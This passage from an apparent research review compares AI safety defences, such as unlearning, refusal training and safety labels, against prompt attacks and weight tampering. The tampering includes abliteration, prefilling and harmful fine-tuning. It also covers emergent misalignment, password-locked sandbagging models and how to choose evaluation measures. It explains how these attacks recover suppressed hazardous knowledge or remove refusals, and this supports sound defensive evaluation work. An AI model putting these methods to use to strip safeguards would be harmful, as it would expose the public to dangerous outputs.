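Filtering training data seems to work for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the documents, but it works much less well for general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, and found that they were not consistently harder to fine-tune into misbehaving than unfiltered ones. Prompts full of harmful examples also made them misbehave. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs no rare facts to be abusive or to try to comply with a harmful request, so removing a small set of documents would not prevent it. They present this as speculation, and the evidence compares separate projects, but it fits what both groups found.

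If they are right, filtering cannot replace the defences that Kuo and colleagues broke. Many of the requests in AdvBench and BeaverTails ask for text such as threats or insults, which any fluent model can write. Filtering has no special knowledge to remove for those requests, so refusal is most of the protection, and it matters a great deal whether refusal survives abliteration. For hazardous biology, abliteration should help an attacker little if the model never learned the subject. Long fine-tuning on good data and a document in the prompt are more informative tests, preferably run one after the other.

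## Defences that resist prompts but fail after fine-tuning

SEAM withstands fine-tuning but fails under abliteration. With many unlearning methods, by contrast, prompts recover little of the suppressed knowledge, but a few steps of fine-tuning recover most of it. The best evidence comes from Che and colleagues, who used the same starting model and attacks for every method.

They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 1,600 excerpts from biology papers as the forget set and up to 1,600 encyclopedia passages as the retain set. They saved each model at eight evenly spaced points during training. A version of TAR released by its developers brought the total to 65 models.

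Each model faced 11 attacks. Five changed only the prompt: two gradient searches for strings of tokens, a search that favours natural-looking text, a second model that rewrites the prompt, and a human-written prompt. Of the other six, which tampered with the model, two perturbed its embeddings or activations, one pruned some of its weights, and three fine-tuned it on encyclopedia text or biology papers.

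Every attack had to work for any question, not just one. Such an attack can hardly push the model towards the correct answer letter each time, so a rise in accuracy is better evidence that the model still had the knowledge.

The table gives each method's accuracy on WMDP-Bio, using the saved model with the highest unlearning score. Guessing yields 0.25, and lower accuracy means better suppression. Gradient difference raises the model's prediction error on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set. PB&J projects the model's activations, and RMU+LAT adds latent adversarial training to RMU.

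| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Rank | Best tampering attack | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 0.70 | 0.75 | – | 0.71 | – |
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 1 | 0.67 | 7 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 2 | 0.66 | 6 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 3 | 0.36 | 1 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 4 | 0.65 | 5 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 5 | 0.64 | 3= |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 6 | 0.57 | 2 |
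| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 7 | 0.71 | 8 |
| RMU+LAT | 0.32 | 0.39 | 8 | 0.64 | 3= |

Representation rerouting ranks second against prompts but sixth against tampering. Gradient difference falls from first to seventh, and RMU rises from sixth to second. ELM looks best without any attack, but it ranks seventh against prompts and last against tampering.

Representation rerouting and RMU each reduced the original model's accuracy by 0.44. The best prompt attack recovered about 5% of that loss for representation rerouting and 18% for RMU, while the best tampering attack recovered 91% and 70% respectively. Someone choosing between the two would therefore prefer representation rerouting for a model that attackers can only prompt, and RMU for one whose weights they can change, though RMU's accuracy of 0.57 after tampering is still a poor result.

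Some of the other rank changes mean very little, because five of the eight methods finished with WMDP-Bio accuracy between 0.64 and 0.67 after tampering. The benchmark has 1,273 questions, so an accuracy near 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.013, and representation rerouting's sixth place is practically a tie for third. Gradient difference probably resisted prompts partly because it damaged the model, which could barely hold a conversation. But even without gradient difference and TAR, the two methods that badly damaged the model's fluency, representation rerouting drops from first of six to fifth and RMU rises from fourth to first. All of these results come from one base model, as Che and colleagues acknowledge.

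The fine-tuning attacks were small, using at most 16 steps and 128 examples. A single step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. Only TAR resisted the attacks, but it reduced general ability, as described earlier.

Che and colleagues also attacked nine ready-made versions of the same Llama model, eight of which had been trained to refuse harmful requests. These included models with circuit breaking and latent adversarial training. Tampering worked on all the safety-trained models, so the weakness is not confined to unlearning.

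### Better alignment that gives no protection

Something similar can happen with alignment more broadly. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the way AI is discussed in pretraining data affects how a model behaves. The team trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which described AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

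The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it faithful either to the developers' goals or to its own. The table gives the share of misaligned choices on the 2,671 questions that Tice and colleagues had used to write the synthetic documents. All four models had the same post-training. The second row shows results with an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

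| Misaligned choices | Ordinary text | AI discussion removed | Added bad examples | Added good examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before post-training | 45% | 31% | 51% | 9% |
| After post-training | 34% | 28% | 21% | 9% |

On the other 1,503 questions, which had no matching documents, the good examples lowered the rate from 40% to 6% before post-training. The improvement was therefore not just memorisation, although both sets of questions have the same two-choice format and cover similar subjects.

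The gain may not extend much further than that. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the same kind of documents on a model about the size of o4-mini. After reasoning training, the documents about good behaviour still helped slightly on the two-choice questions. On most of the chat tests, the model trained on them scored about the same as the one trained on documents about bad behaviour, and on agent tests neither differed significantly from a model trained without such documents. OpenAI left out safety training and used only 340 million tokens of documents, so a larger amount might have more effect.

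Tice and colleagues then fine-tuned their four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Each dataset made all four broadly misaligned, and no pretraining mixture was consistently better than the others. Misalignment also rose substantially on the two-choice questions, so the change of test does not fully explain the lost advantage.

In a similar comparison, *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports emergent misalignment rates of 6.6% to 7.3% after fine-tuning for two alignment-pretrained models and an unfiltered baseline of the same size. The 95% confidence intervals all lay between 5.3% and 9.0%, so any protection could be only a few percentage points. These figures can't be subtracted from those in the table because they come from a different test, so a fall from 9% to 7% would not mean that fine-tuning had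 improved the model.

Alignment pretraining held up much better after harmless fine-tuning than after fine-tuning on bad advice. When Tice and colleagues trained the models further on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, misalignment stayed close to its level after post-training. A company worried about its customers' ordinary fine-tuning might therefore find alignment pretraining useful. Testers would conclude that it was robust or that it did nothing, depending on whether they used only harmless data or only bad advice.

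The bad-advice test may be unusually severe, because Schreiber and Goldstein found misalignment harder to separate from learning the task when the training data was medical advice than when it was insecure code. They also found a correlation of 0.90 between model size and misalignment after medical fine-tuning, so the 7% rate in these fairly small models could be higher in larger ones.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) may explain why alignment pretraining did not help. In its experiments, a model fit narrow bad data better by becoming generally misaligned than by misbehaving only on the subject it was trained on. The general solution was also more stable under perturbation. Teaching the narrow version required adding a penalty to the training loss. If training favours the general solution this strongly, a better starting point might not be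 enough to prevent it.

Pretraining can still affect how far misbehaviour spreads, at least in a simplified setting. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) trained small models on artificial tasks that each had an aligned and a misaligned version. It varied how much of the misaligned version appeared in pretraining, aligned the models, and then fine-tuned them for eight steps on the misaligned version of one task in one domain. The change spread further when pretraining had included more misaligned data. For the harder task, the change in other domains rose from about 20% to 37% of the change in the trained domain. Tice's filtering removed discussion of AI, not bad advice, so it may have targeted the wrong part of the pretraining data to limit this spread.

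Inoculation prompting did much better than alignment pretraining in the same experiments. A strong inoculation prompt lowered emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in all three models. However, Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models can still misbehave under some harmless system prompts.

### Safety reflection in pretraining

A defence can also improve on both measures. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, taught models to check their own text as they write. They split pretraining documents into segments of up to 100 words and used a small classifier to add a label after each one, saying whether the segment was safe or naming the kind of harm. They ended the document after an unsafe segment, so the model learned to stop there. They labelled the answers in the post-training data the same way.

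The models had 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens. Li and colleagues compared models trained with the labels at neither stage, one stage or both to measure what each stage contributed. The table gives the share of answers that GPT-5.4-mini judged to comply with a harmful request. The prefilling attack supplied the first 20 characters of a harmful answer, and the gradient search used requests from AdvBench and DirectHarm4, a similar set.

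| Labels used in | Prefilling | Gradient search, DirectHarm4 | Gradient search, AdvBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither stage | 64.2% | 21.2% | 35.7% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 22.4% | 60.2% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| Both stages | 7.5% | 2.9% | 1.6% |

Labels in pretraining alone did not help, presumably because the post-training data had none and the model stopped using them. Most of the gain came from post-training, but adding labels to pretraining as well more than halved the remaining prefilling successes. The judge counted vague answers and expressions of willingness to help as compliance, so the rates probably overstate how much usable help the attacker got.

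Li and colleagues fine-tuned the models on either school mathematics or harmful answers. After the mathematics, the models with labels at one or both stages remained safe. After the harmful answers, the model that learned the labels only in post-training soon stopped using them, while the one that learned them at both stages complied with 7% of harmful requests. A model without labels complied with more than 75%, as did SafeLM, an earlier model whose developers had filtered and rewritten its pretraining data.

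These results assume that a provider controls the fine-tuning. The provider mixed about 30 examples from the model's own post-training data into each customer's data, and at deployment it added a marker to the prompt that cued the model to begin with a label. When Li and colleagues removed both measures, compliance rose from 0% to 20.75% after fine-tuning on mathematics and from 7% to 79.5% after fine-tuning on harmful answers. Someone who downloaded the weights could fine-tune and run the model without either measure. For a fine-tuning service, the defence resists both prompts and fine-tuning better than the same defence taught only in post-training. For open weights, it is another defence that resists prompts but fails after harmful fine-tuning.

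The same paper tests why removing harmful data may not be enough. Li and colleagues built an artificial medical world in which drugs cause good or bad outcomes, and counted a request as harmful only if it asked how to cause a bad outcome. They removed every document that answered such a request but kept those that listed a drug's side effects. The small models trained on the remaining data could still work out harmful answers from the side effects. Prefilling obtained harmful answers to 30.6% of requests, and harmless fine-tuning raised the rate to 43.2%. Removing every mention of a bad outcome brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from about 73% to 54%. With the safety labels, the rates were 7.6% and 2.2% respectively, and accuracy was 75%. This is a toy setting with simple reasoning, but a real filter could easily leave in information that allows similar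 inferences.

### Fine-tuning as a thin wrapper

These failures may occur because safety training and unlearning change how a model uses its abilities but not the abilities themselves. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, tested this on small models whose abilities they knew in advance. They made some by translating a program directly into a transformer's weights and trained others on artificial grammars.

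In one experiment, the original model could count how often a certain letter appeared in a string. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned it to count a different letter, using strings in which the two counts always differed by the same number. The model could get the right answer by counting the old letter and adding that number, and its answers were wrong on strings without the fixed difference. They call such an addition a wrapper. If $C$ is the original ability and $g$ the small change learned on top of it, the fine-tuned model computes

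$$y = g(C(x))$$

and $C$ is still intact underneath.

Three experiments tested this. Pruning a few weights or neurons brought back the original behaviour. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations could still recover the original answer. Further fine-tuning on a small part of the original data restored the ability within a few steps, much faster than learning it from scratch. Small language models trained on children's stories gave similar results. However, the definition of an ability is idealised, and none of the experiments involved a large model trained to refuse.

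The unlearning results fit the wrapper account well. A 25-point rise on WMDP-Bio is more than 300 additional correct answers, and a model is unlikely to learn so much biology in one step from 64 examples. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained, which had never seen most of the material, were still behind after about 10,000 steps. The studies used different models and attacks, but the gap is very large.

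The safety-reflection experiment also supports the account, since the habit lasted longer when the model had learned it in pretraining as well. The evidence is not conclusive, because that model had seen far more labels in total.

The wrapper account explains emergent misalignment less well. Tice and colleagues taught good behaviour in pretraining, and it survived a long run of harmless fine-tuning, so it does not seem to be a thin layer over different underlying behaviour. Yet it gave no protection against fine-tuning on bad advice. Early learning may help a behaviour last through ordinary training without preventing new data from teaching the opposite.

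### Refusal in the first few tokens

Another explanation is that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, as Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. A model learns from ordinary text that an answer beginning with "I cannot" naturally continues as a refusal. Safety training can therefore make the model look safe just by making it more likely to start with those words.

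In a test of two base models with no safety training, Llama-2-7B answered 68.6% of harmful requests by default, but only 2.1% when its reply was made to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". With the same opening, Gemma-7B's rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%.

Qi and colleagues then measured how much the safety-trained models differed from the base models at each point in a harmful answer. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions and grows as the predictions move apart:

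$$D_k = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the harmful request, $y_{<k}$ is the part of the harmful answer before token $k$, and π is a model's probability for each possible next token. The divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. An attacker who gets past those tokens therefore faces a model close to the base model. As Qi and colleagues supplied more of a harmful answer, the trained models' compliance rose from near zero to over 50%.

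Fine-tuning on harmful answers has its largest effect on the first tokens of the answer. The safety-trained model gives these tokens a very low probability, so the loss and gradients there are large. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

These measurements show that predictions for the first tokens change the most, but not that this change breaks the model's safety training. Qi and colleagues tested the link more directly by adding a term to the fine-tuning loss that limits how far those predictions can move, and the safety training lasted longer. This defence is useful to a provider that runs the fine-tuning, but someone with the weights would leave the term out.

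Later work supports part of this explanation and complicates the rest. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary preference training (DPO) with a staged version. Across three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer, suppression averaged 9.0 on the paper's scale with staged training and 3.3 with ordinary DPO. The staged models also resisted prefilling better, as the explanation predicts, although the two kinds of training may differ in other ways.

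*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn partway through an answer and examined the model's activations at that point. From these, a simple classifier could tell harmful answers from harmless ones, and its accuracy rose as the answer got longer. The activations at the answer's own tokens were much less informative. The model therefore still carries information about harm deep into an answer, but the effect of that information on the output is shallow.

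However, extending safety deeper into an answer is not enough to protect a model from fine-tuning. The labels used by Li and colleagues recur throughout an answer and made prefilling attacks succeed much less often, but harmful fine-tuning without the provider's measures still brought compliance to 79.5%. Their ordinary post-training data also contained examples of the kind Qi and colleagues recommend, in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. The small model without labels still complied with 64.2% of prefilled requests, so those examples do not guarantee resistance to prefilling either.

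Newer models may be harder to jailbreak by prefilling only the first tokens of their responses. In tests by Kuo and colleagues, prefilling had little effect on the undefended Llama-3.1, but abliteration removed most of its refusals. A low success rate for prefilling attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist attacks on its weights.

### Training against inputs

The third explanation follows from what the training measures. A defence that trains against adversarial prompts tries to solve something like

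$$\min_{\theta} \max_{x' \in X} L(\theta, x')$$

where $X$ is the set of prompts the simulated attacker may use and $L$ is high when the model answers harmfully. The loss is always calculated at the current weights θ. Someone who fine-tunes the model moves the weights to θ + Δ, and nothing in this objective requires the loss to stay low there, even when Δ is very small.

Rosati and colleagues' proof uses an extreme example, a one-weight model that no prompt can get an answer out of, but whose answers all become correct after one gradient step. A model can therefore resist prompts perfectly and have almost no resistance to training, although this doesn't mean that real defences always have such a large gap.

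Latent adversarial training is a partial test because it trains a model against changes to its activations, which are closer to weight changes than new prompts are. It did not help in Che and colleagues' table, where the best tampering attack raised accuracy by 0.32 for RMU with latent adversarial training and by 0.31 without it. CRL also made no difference against malicious fine-tuning in TamperBench.

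TAR, which trains against simulated changes to the weights, was the only method in the table that fine-tuning did not largely undo. This explanation predicts that result, but TAR's loss of general ability makes it a poor test of the explanation. RepNoise was also designed to withstand harmful fine-tuning, but it alters the released model's representations instead of simulating an attack on the weights. Its accuracy after the best tampering attack was 0.65, close to that of the methods designed only for unlearning.

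## Whether one measure can predict the other

One test could replace the others, saving a lot of work, if it gave an upper estimate of harm that other attacks rarely exceed or predicted the other results closely enough to rank defences. An attack that raised every model to 70% on hazardous biology questions would give a safe upper estimate, but it would not help anyone choose between defences.

Most of the evidence comes from Che and colleagues, who ran the same 11 attacks on 65 unlearned versions of one Llama 3 model.

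### How many dimensions robustness has

They put the results in a table with a row for each model and a column for each attack. Each entry $A_{ij}$ was the rise in WMDP-Bio accuracy of model $i$ under attack $j$. They then used principal component analysis, which looks for a few weighted combinations of the columns that account for most of the differences between the rows. Before the analysis, they subtracted each column's average and gave more weight to models with a higher unlearning score $S_i$:

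$$\tilde{A}_{ij} = \sqrt{S_i}\,(A_{ij} - \bar{A}_j)$$

Three components explained 89% of the variation, which means, roughly, that three numbers per model are enough to reconstruct most of the differences among the 11 results. Che and colleagues take this as a sign that different attacks exploit related weaknesses.

A tester still has to run all 11 attacks to calculate any component, because each one mixes them all. Che and colleagues do not mention rescaling the columns. If they did not rescale them, the attacks with the largest effects dominate the components. Among the best saved models, the strongest tampering attack raised accuracy by more than 0.3 for seven of the eight methods, while the strongest prompt attack never raised it by more than 0.14. The 89% may therefore describe tampering attacks much better than prompt attacks.

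The attacks also did not line up along a single dimension, as they would if one test could replace the rest. The first component separated the two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers (LoRA and full) from the other attacks. Che and colleagues also grouped the attacks by how closely their results correlated. A correlation of 1 means two attacks' results rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The prompt attacks had correlations of 0.78 to 0.97 with one another. The tampering attacks correlated less consistently with one another and with the prompt attacks.

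Pruning, which deletes the least important weights, and fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text both behaved like the prompt attacks that do not use gradients. Fine-tuning on biology papers behaved differently from the other attacks, and its two versions, full fine-tuning and LoRA, resembled each other less than the prompt attacks resembled the attacks on activations. Even a full fine-tuning result may therefore not reliably predict a LoRA result.

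### Fine-tuning as an upper estimate

There is stronger evidence that fine-tuning gives an upper estimate of what prompt attacks can achieve. For each model, Che and colleagues compared the better of two biology fine-tuning attacks with the best of five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning matched or beat the prompts on 64 of the 65 models. AISI then supplied a private attack that only its own researchers on the paper could see, and fine-tuning matched or beat that on 60 of 65. The private attack is the more convincing test, because the other researchers could not have tuned the comparison around it. Fine-tuning was also more efficient, taking a few dozen training steps at most, whereas one of the gradient searches for prompts ran the model forward at least 5,120 times.

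Che and colleagues write in their list of contributions that fine-tuning attacks can "over-estimate a model's robustness" to unseen prompt attacks. They must mean that these attacks over-estimate the model's vulnerability, since fine-tuning usually succeeded more often than prompts did. The difference matters because an estimate that overstated robustness would be dangerous to rely on.

The upper estimate that fine-tuning attacks give for jailbreaks is only an observed pattern. Someone who has the weights can also use any prompt, so the worst possible attack on the weights is at least as bad as the worst possible prompt. But a tester runs only a few short fine-tuning attacks, and a good prompt can beat those, as AISI's did on five models.

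In the refusal experiment, fine-tuning matched or beat the best of the five prompt attacks on eight of the nine models. The exception was an "uncensored" model that its developer had already trained to comply with everything. But fine-tuning did not generally beat Cascade, a private attack by the company Haize Labs that works over several turns of conversation. An upper estimate from fine-tuning may therefore hold against standard prompt attacks but fail against stronger ones.

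The choice of tampering attack matters too. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tests password-locked models, which hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Earlier research had found that fine-tuning brought out such abilities but steering the model's activations did not. The paper's different method of editing activations matches fine-tuning on eleven models. A tester relying on the earlier steering method would have underestimated what these models could do, even though steering is a form of tampering.

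No one seems to have directly replicated the comparison by Che and colleagues on another model family. The closest evidence is a small test by Kuo and colleagues on models with one to two billion parameters. The table gives the share of BeaverTails requests on which each attack succeeded.

| Model family | SEAM, prefilling | SEAM, abliteration | TAR, prefilling | TAR, abliteration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
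| Llama | 17% | 23% | 3% | 16% |
| Qwen | 34% | 16% | 2% | 26% |
| Gemma | 16% | 80% | 4% | 76% |

Abliteration, the tampering attack, succeeded more often than prefilling in five of the six comparisons. In the sixth, Qwen with SEAM, prefilling succeeded about twice as often, so abliteration would have given a poor upper estimate. Under prefilling, TAR ranked ahead of SEAM in every model family, but under abliteration it ranked behind SEAM on Qwen. These attacks are rough substitutes for the ones Che and colleagues used.

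Fine-tuning gives an upper estimate of what prompts can recover. If it recovers very little, prompts will probably recover little as well, but if it recovers nearly everything, the tester has learned almost nothing about prompts. For example, a company that keeps its weights private might wrongly reject representation rerouting because it did poorly under tampering, even though it resisted the prompt attacks well.

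### Predicting the ranking

The best tampering attack beat the best prompt attack on all eight unlearning methods, so tampering success was an upper estimate of prompt-attack success in every case. However, it did not predict how the methods ranked against prompt attacks. The correlation between the two rankings was about −0.16, which is indistinguishable from zero with only eight methods.

Other studies have the same difficulty. In TamperBench, the undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters were almost equally harmful under their worst attacks, so they are hard to tell apart on that measure. In the REBEL experiments, two unlearned models relearned hazardous biology along similar curves but leaked very different amounts under questioning.

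Milder tampering is a more promising predictor. Across the 65 models, the success of pruning, harmless fine-tuning and perturbing the embeddings or activations correlated positively with the success of prompt attacks. Pruning and harmless fine-tuning also correlated with AISI's private attack. Neither teaches the model any biology, so they presumably work only where the suppression is fragile, and prompt attacks may depend on the same fragility.

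Part of this correlation may arise because the 65 models include checkpoints from early in unlearning, which still answer most of the questions correctly. Any attack therefore has little room to raise their scores, and much less than it has with a thoroughly unlearned model. This alone would make the results of different attacks correlate. Che and colleagues gave the early checkpoints less weight, which reduces the problem but may not remove it.

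They also tested whether tampering results improve a forecast of the strongest prompt attack. They used linear regression, which predicts one number as a weighted sum of others. The target was the success of the strongest prompt attack on each model, and the inputs were the results of a few other attacks. They fitted the weights on all but one unlearning method and tested the forecast on the method they had left out. The usual measure of such a forecast is

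$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \mu)^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the true value for model $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the forecast and μ is the average over the models used for fitting. A perfect forecast scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

With four inputs, the best combination of prompt attacks scored 0.77, and the best combination scored 0.83 when tampering attacks could also be included. The main text reports these figures as *r* (a correlation), but the appendix describes the same analysis in terms of R². The share of variation explained rises from 59% to 69% if the figures are correlations, or from 77% to 83% if they are R² values. The second reading fits better, because the appendix gives the gain in R² as 0.05 to 0.1.

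The gain is modest either way, and some of it may be luck. Che and colleagues held out one of six prompt attacks, counting AISI's, at a time. That left five ways to choose four prompt attacks, but 330 ways to choose four of all 11 remaining attacks. The best of 330 noisy forecasts will tend to beat the best of five even if the tampering attacks add no information.

Che and colleagues argue that the experiment probably understates how much tampering results help the forecast. The two strongest prompt attacks, both gradient searches, had a correlation of 0.88 with each other, so when one was held out, the forecast could still use the other. A new real-world attack might resemble none of the known ones, and tampering results might then help more. The argument is reasonable, but the experiment cannot test it. When the target was the average prompt attack instead of the strongest, adding tampering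 results did not consistently improve the forecast.

The forecasts also transfer better to new attacks than to new subjects. Scores on AISI's own test of dangerous biology knowledge had a correlation of 0.64 with WMDP-Bio scores. After Che and colleagues removed the part of the AISI scores that WMDP-Bio predicted, most tampering results were only weakly related to the remainder. Pruning and harmless fine-tuning were again the exceptions.

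### Too few independent models

The 65 models probably provide closer to eight independent cases than 65. All of them descend from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and 64 are checkpoints from eight training runs. Checkpoints from the same run have much in common, so they are not independent evidence. Che and colleagues acknowledge this and use their p-values only as a rough guide to patterns in the data.

In the refusal experiment, which used nine separately trained models, Che and colleagues found no reliable correlation between tampering and the five prompt attacks, although tampering did correlate with Cascade. With nine models, a correlation must exceed about 0.67 to be distinguishable from zero at the 5% level, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate relationship or produced one by chance.

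*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) shows how unstable correlations from such small samples can be. The paper compares models on safety benchmarks for agents, which are models that act through tools. Two of the safety scores had a rank correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. Another correlation, with MMLU, fell from 0.85 for the first nine models to 0.16 for 20.

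The paper also applies a stricter rule for counting components, which keeps a component only if it explains more variation than expected from random data of the same size. With 18 models and five variables, no component passed. In the refusal experiment by Che and colleagues, three components explained 96% of the variation. But its nine models can differ in at most eight dimensions, so this is much less surprising than it would be with hundreds of models.

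The set of prompt attacks was narrow too, so the "worst case" that Che and colleagues forecast is only the worst of six attacks. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) reproduces 30 published jailbreaks and runs them against ten models. None exceeded a 90% success rate on more than eight models, and only 13 reached 70% on six or more. A small or outdated set of attacks can miss a model's particular weaknesses.

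### Strong jailbreaks and strong fine-tuning attacks

The attacks may be related even if the rankings of defences are not. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) studied whether a prompt that works well as a jailbreak also makes a stronger fine-tuning attack. They fine-tuned models from OpenAI and Google through those companies' services, and one from Anthropic through Amazon's. The standard dataset had 100 harmful examples hidden among 4,900 harmless ones, because a larger share of harmful examples tended to set off the companies' checks. In jailbreak-tuning, each harmful example also contained a particular jailbreak, and the attacker used the same jailbreak on the fine-tuned model.

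They compared each jailbreak's harmfulness score on the original model with its score after jailbreak-tuning. They report a consistent positive correlation but give only plots with fitted lines, not a coefficient. The pattern remained when they left out the jailbreaks that scored zero on the original model. They caution that there were few data points, especially for jailbreaks that worked well as prompts alone.

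Because of this correlation, an attacker, or a tester imitating one, could look for the strongest prompts first and use only those for fine-tuning. This could save time and money, since a fine-tuning job on a closed model cost about $50 on average and took between one and a half and four hours, while trying a prompt costs very little.

Some text that has no effect as a jailbreak can make fine-tuning much more harmful. Training GPT-4o on plain harmful examples gave a harmfulness score of about 0.35, and adding a harmless style instruction, such as a request for a formal answer, raised it to 0.7 or more. Choosing fine-tuning attacks only by their strength as jailbreak prompts would miss this one.

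Murphy and colleagues compared jailbreaks on the same model, whereas someone choosing a defence has to compare models under the same attack. A correlation across jailbreaks does not imply a correlation across models. Even if jailbreak X is more effective than jailbreak Y on every model, both as a prompt and in fine-tuning, the model that best resists X as a prompt could still be the one that fine-tuning damages most. In their study the strongest form of jailbreak-tuning brought every model close to the maximum score, so the results could hardly be used to rank the models.

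### Agreement between safety benchmarks

Testers have to decide whether one benchmark is enough to score a given attack. For TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues reported only StrongREJECT in their main results, and justified this by its correlation with three other tests of whether a model answers harmful requests. After tampering, increases in the StrongREJECT score had a correlation of 0.71 with increases on JailbreakBench, 0.66 with SafetyGap and 0.54 with Policy-Eval.

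The squared correlations give the share of variation that each pair of measures has in common, which is about 50%, 44% and 29%. An attack that greatly raises one score will therefore usually raise the others. The correlations are too weak to settle which of two similar defences is better, because the defences' order could easily change with the benchmark.

Some of the agreement may also come from how benchmarks score answers. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. Benchmarks that claimed to measure the same safety concept, such as refusal or bias, often correlated weakly, and some correlations were near or below zero. Whether two benchmarks both used a language model as judge predicted their agreement better than whether they measured the same concept. For example, a multiple-choice test of refusal ranked models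 more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests with written answers.

A concept like refusal may have several parts that vary separately, so Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. They also tested models as released, with no attack. Still, their result is a reason to be cautious when comparing a multiple-choice score such as WMDP-Bio with a judged score such as StrongREJECT. When the two scores lead to different conclusions about a defence, the cause may be the test format.

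For agents, the rankings may not agree at all. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compares the rankings of twelve models on four safety benchmarks using Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and averages about 0.25 for four unrelated rankings. The result was 0.10. The benchmarks covered different risks, including harmful requests and malicious instructions hidden in documents, so some disagreement was to be expected.

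Prediction works best within one kind of measure. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, forecast a model's attack success rate from a few prompts. They sent the same prompts to 79 models, converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and mapped the models so that those with similar answers were close together. They forecast a new model's rate by combining its neighbours' known rates with its own results on the few prompts.

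With 50 prompts instead of the full 2,622, the combined method identified the most vulnerable quarter of models with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.25. Prompts with no harmful content were about as useful for building the map as typical harmful ones. The ranking of models depended little on the judge. Success rates from phrase matching and from a GPT-4o-mini judge had a correlation of 0.86 across the models, although Souly and colleagues had found phrase matching very poor at ranking jailbreaks.

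This could make repeated jailbreak testing much less expensive, for instance when a provider changes its system prompt every week. But Helm and colleagues forecast only the success of single-turn prompts, and they did not fine-tune any model. The method also assumes that models that give similar answers are about equally vulnerable. That assumption is doubtful for fine-tuning, because rescaling a model's weights can change how quickly an attack works without changing the model's answers.

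## Choosing the primary measure and reporting the rest

No test predicts the others well enough to replace them, so anyone comparing defences has to decide which measure counts most. It is best to decide before seeing the results, because afterwards almost every defence has some measure on which it looks good. The decision takes seven steps:

1. Write the claim about the defence in one sentence.
2. Name the attacker's access: prompts, a fine-tuning service or the weights.
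3. Name what must survive, which may be refusal, the absence of some knowledge, or good behaviour after the developer's own later training.
4. Choose as the primary measure the one that could prove the claim false.
5. Fix the attack budget, the judge and the utility constraint before running any test.
6. Set pass marks for the secondary measures.
7. Rank the candidate defences on every measure and look for rank reversals, where the better of two defences changes with the measure.

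### From a claim to a measure

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends starting from a company's own policies and turning each rule into a requirement. For example, a rule that customers may not use the model for cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use. The institute also advises developers to state which attackers they have in mind and what they are assuming. Without those details, no test could disprove a claim such as "the model is robust". A testable claim would be that a customer who spends ten hours writing prompts will not find a universal jailbreak for biology questions.

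For an open-weight model, a developer's claim about a safeguard has to be about the cost of removing it, for example that removal costs more than $10,000. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* concludes that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make removal onerous, and a claim that nobody can remove a safeguard is false.

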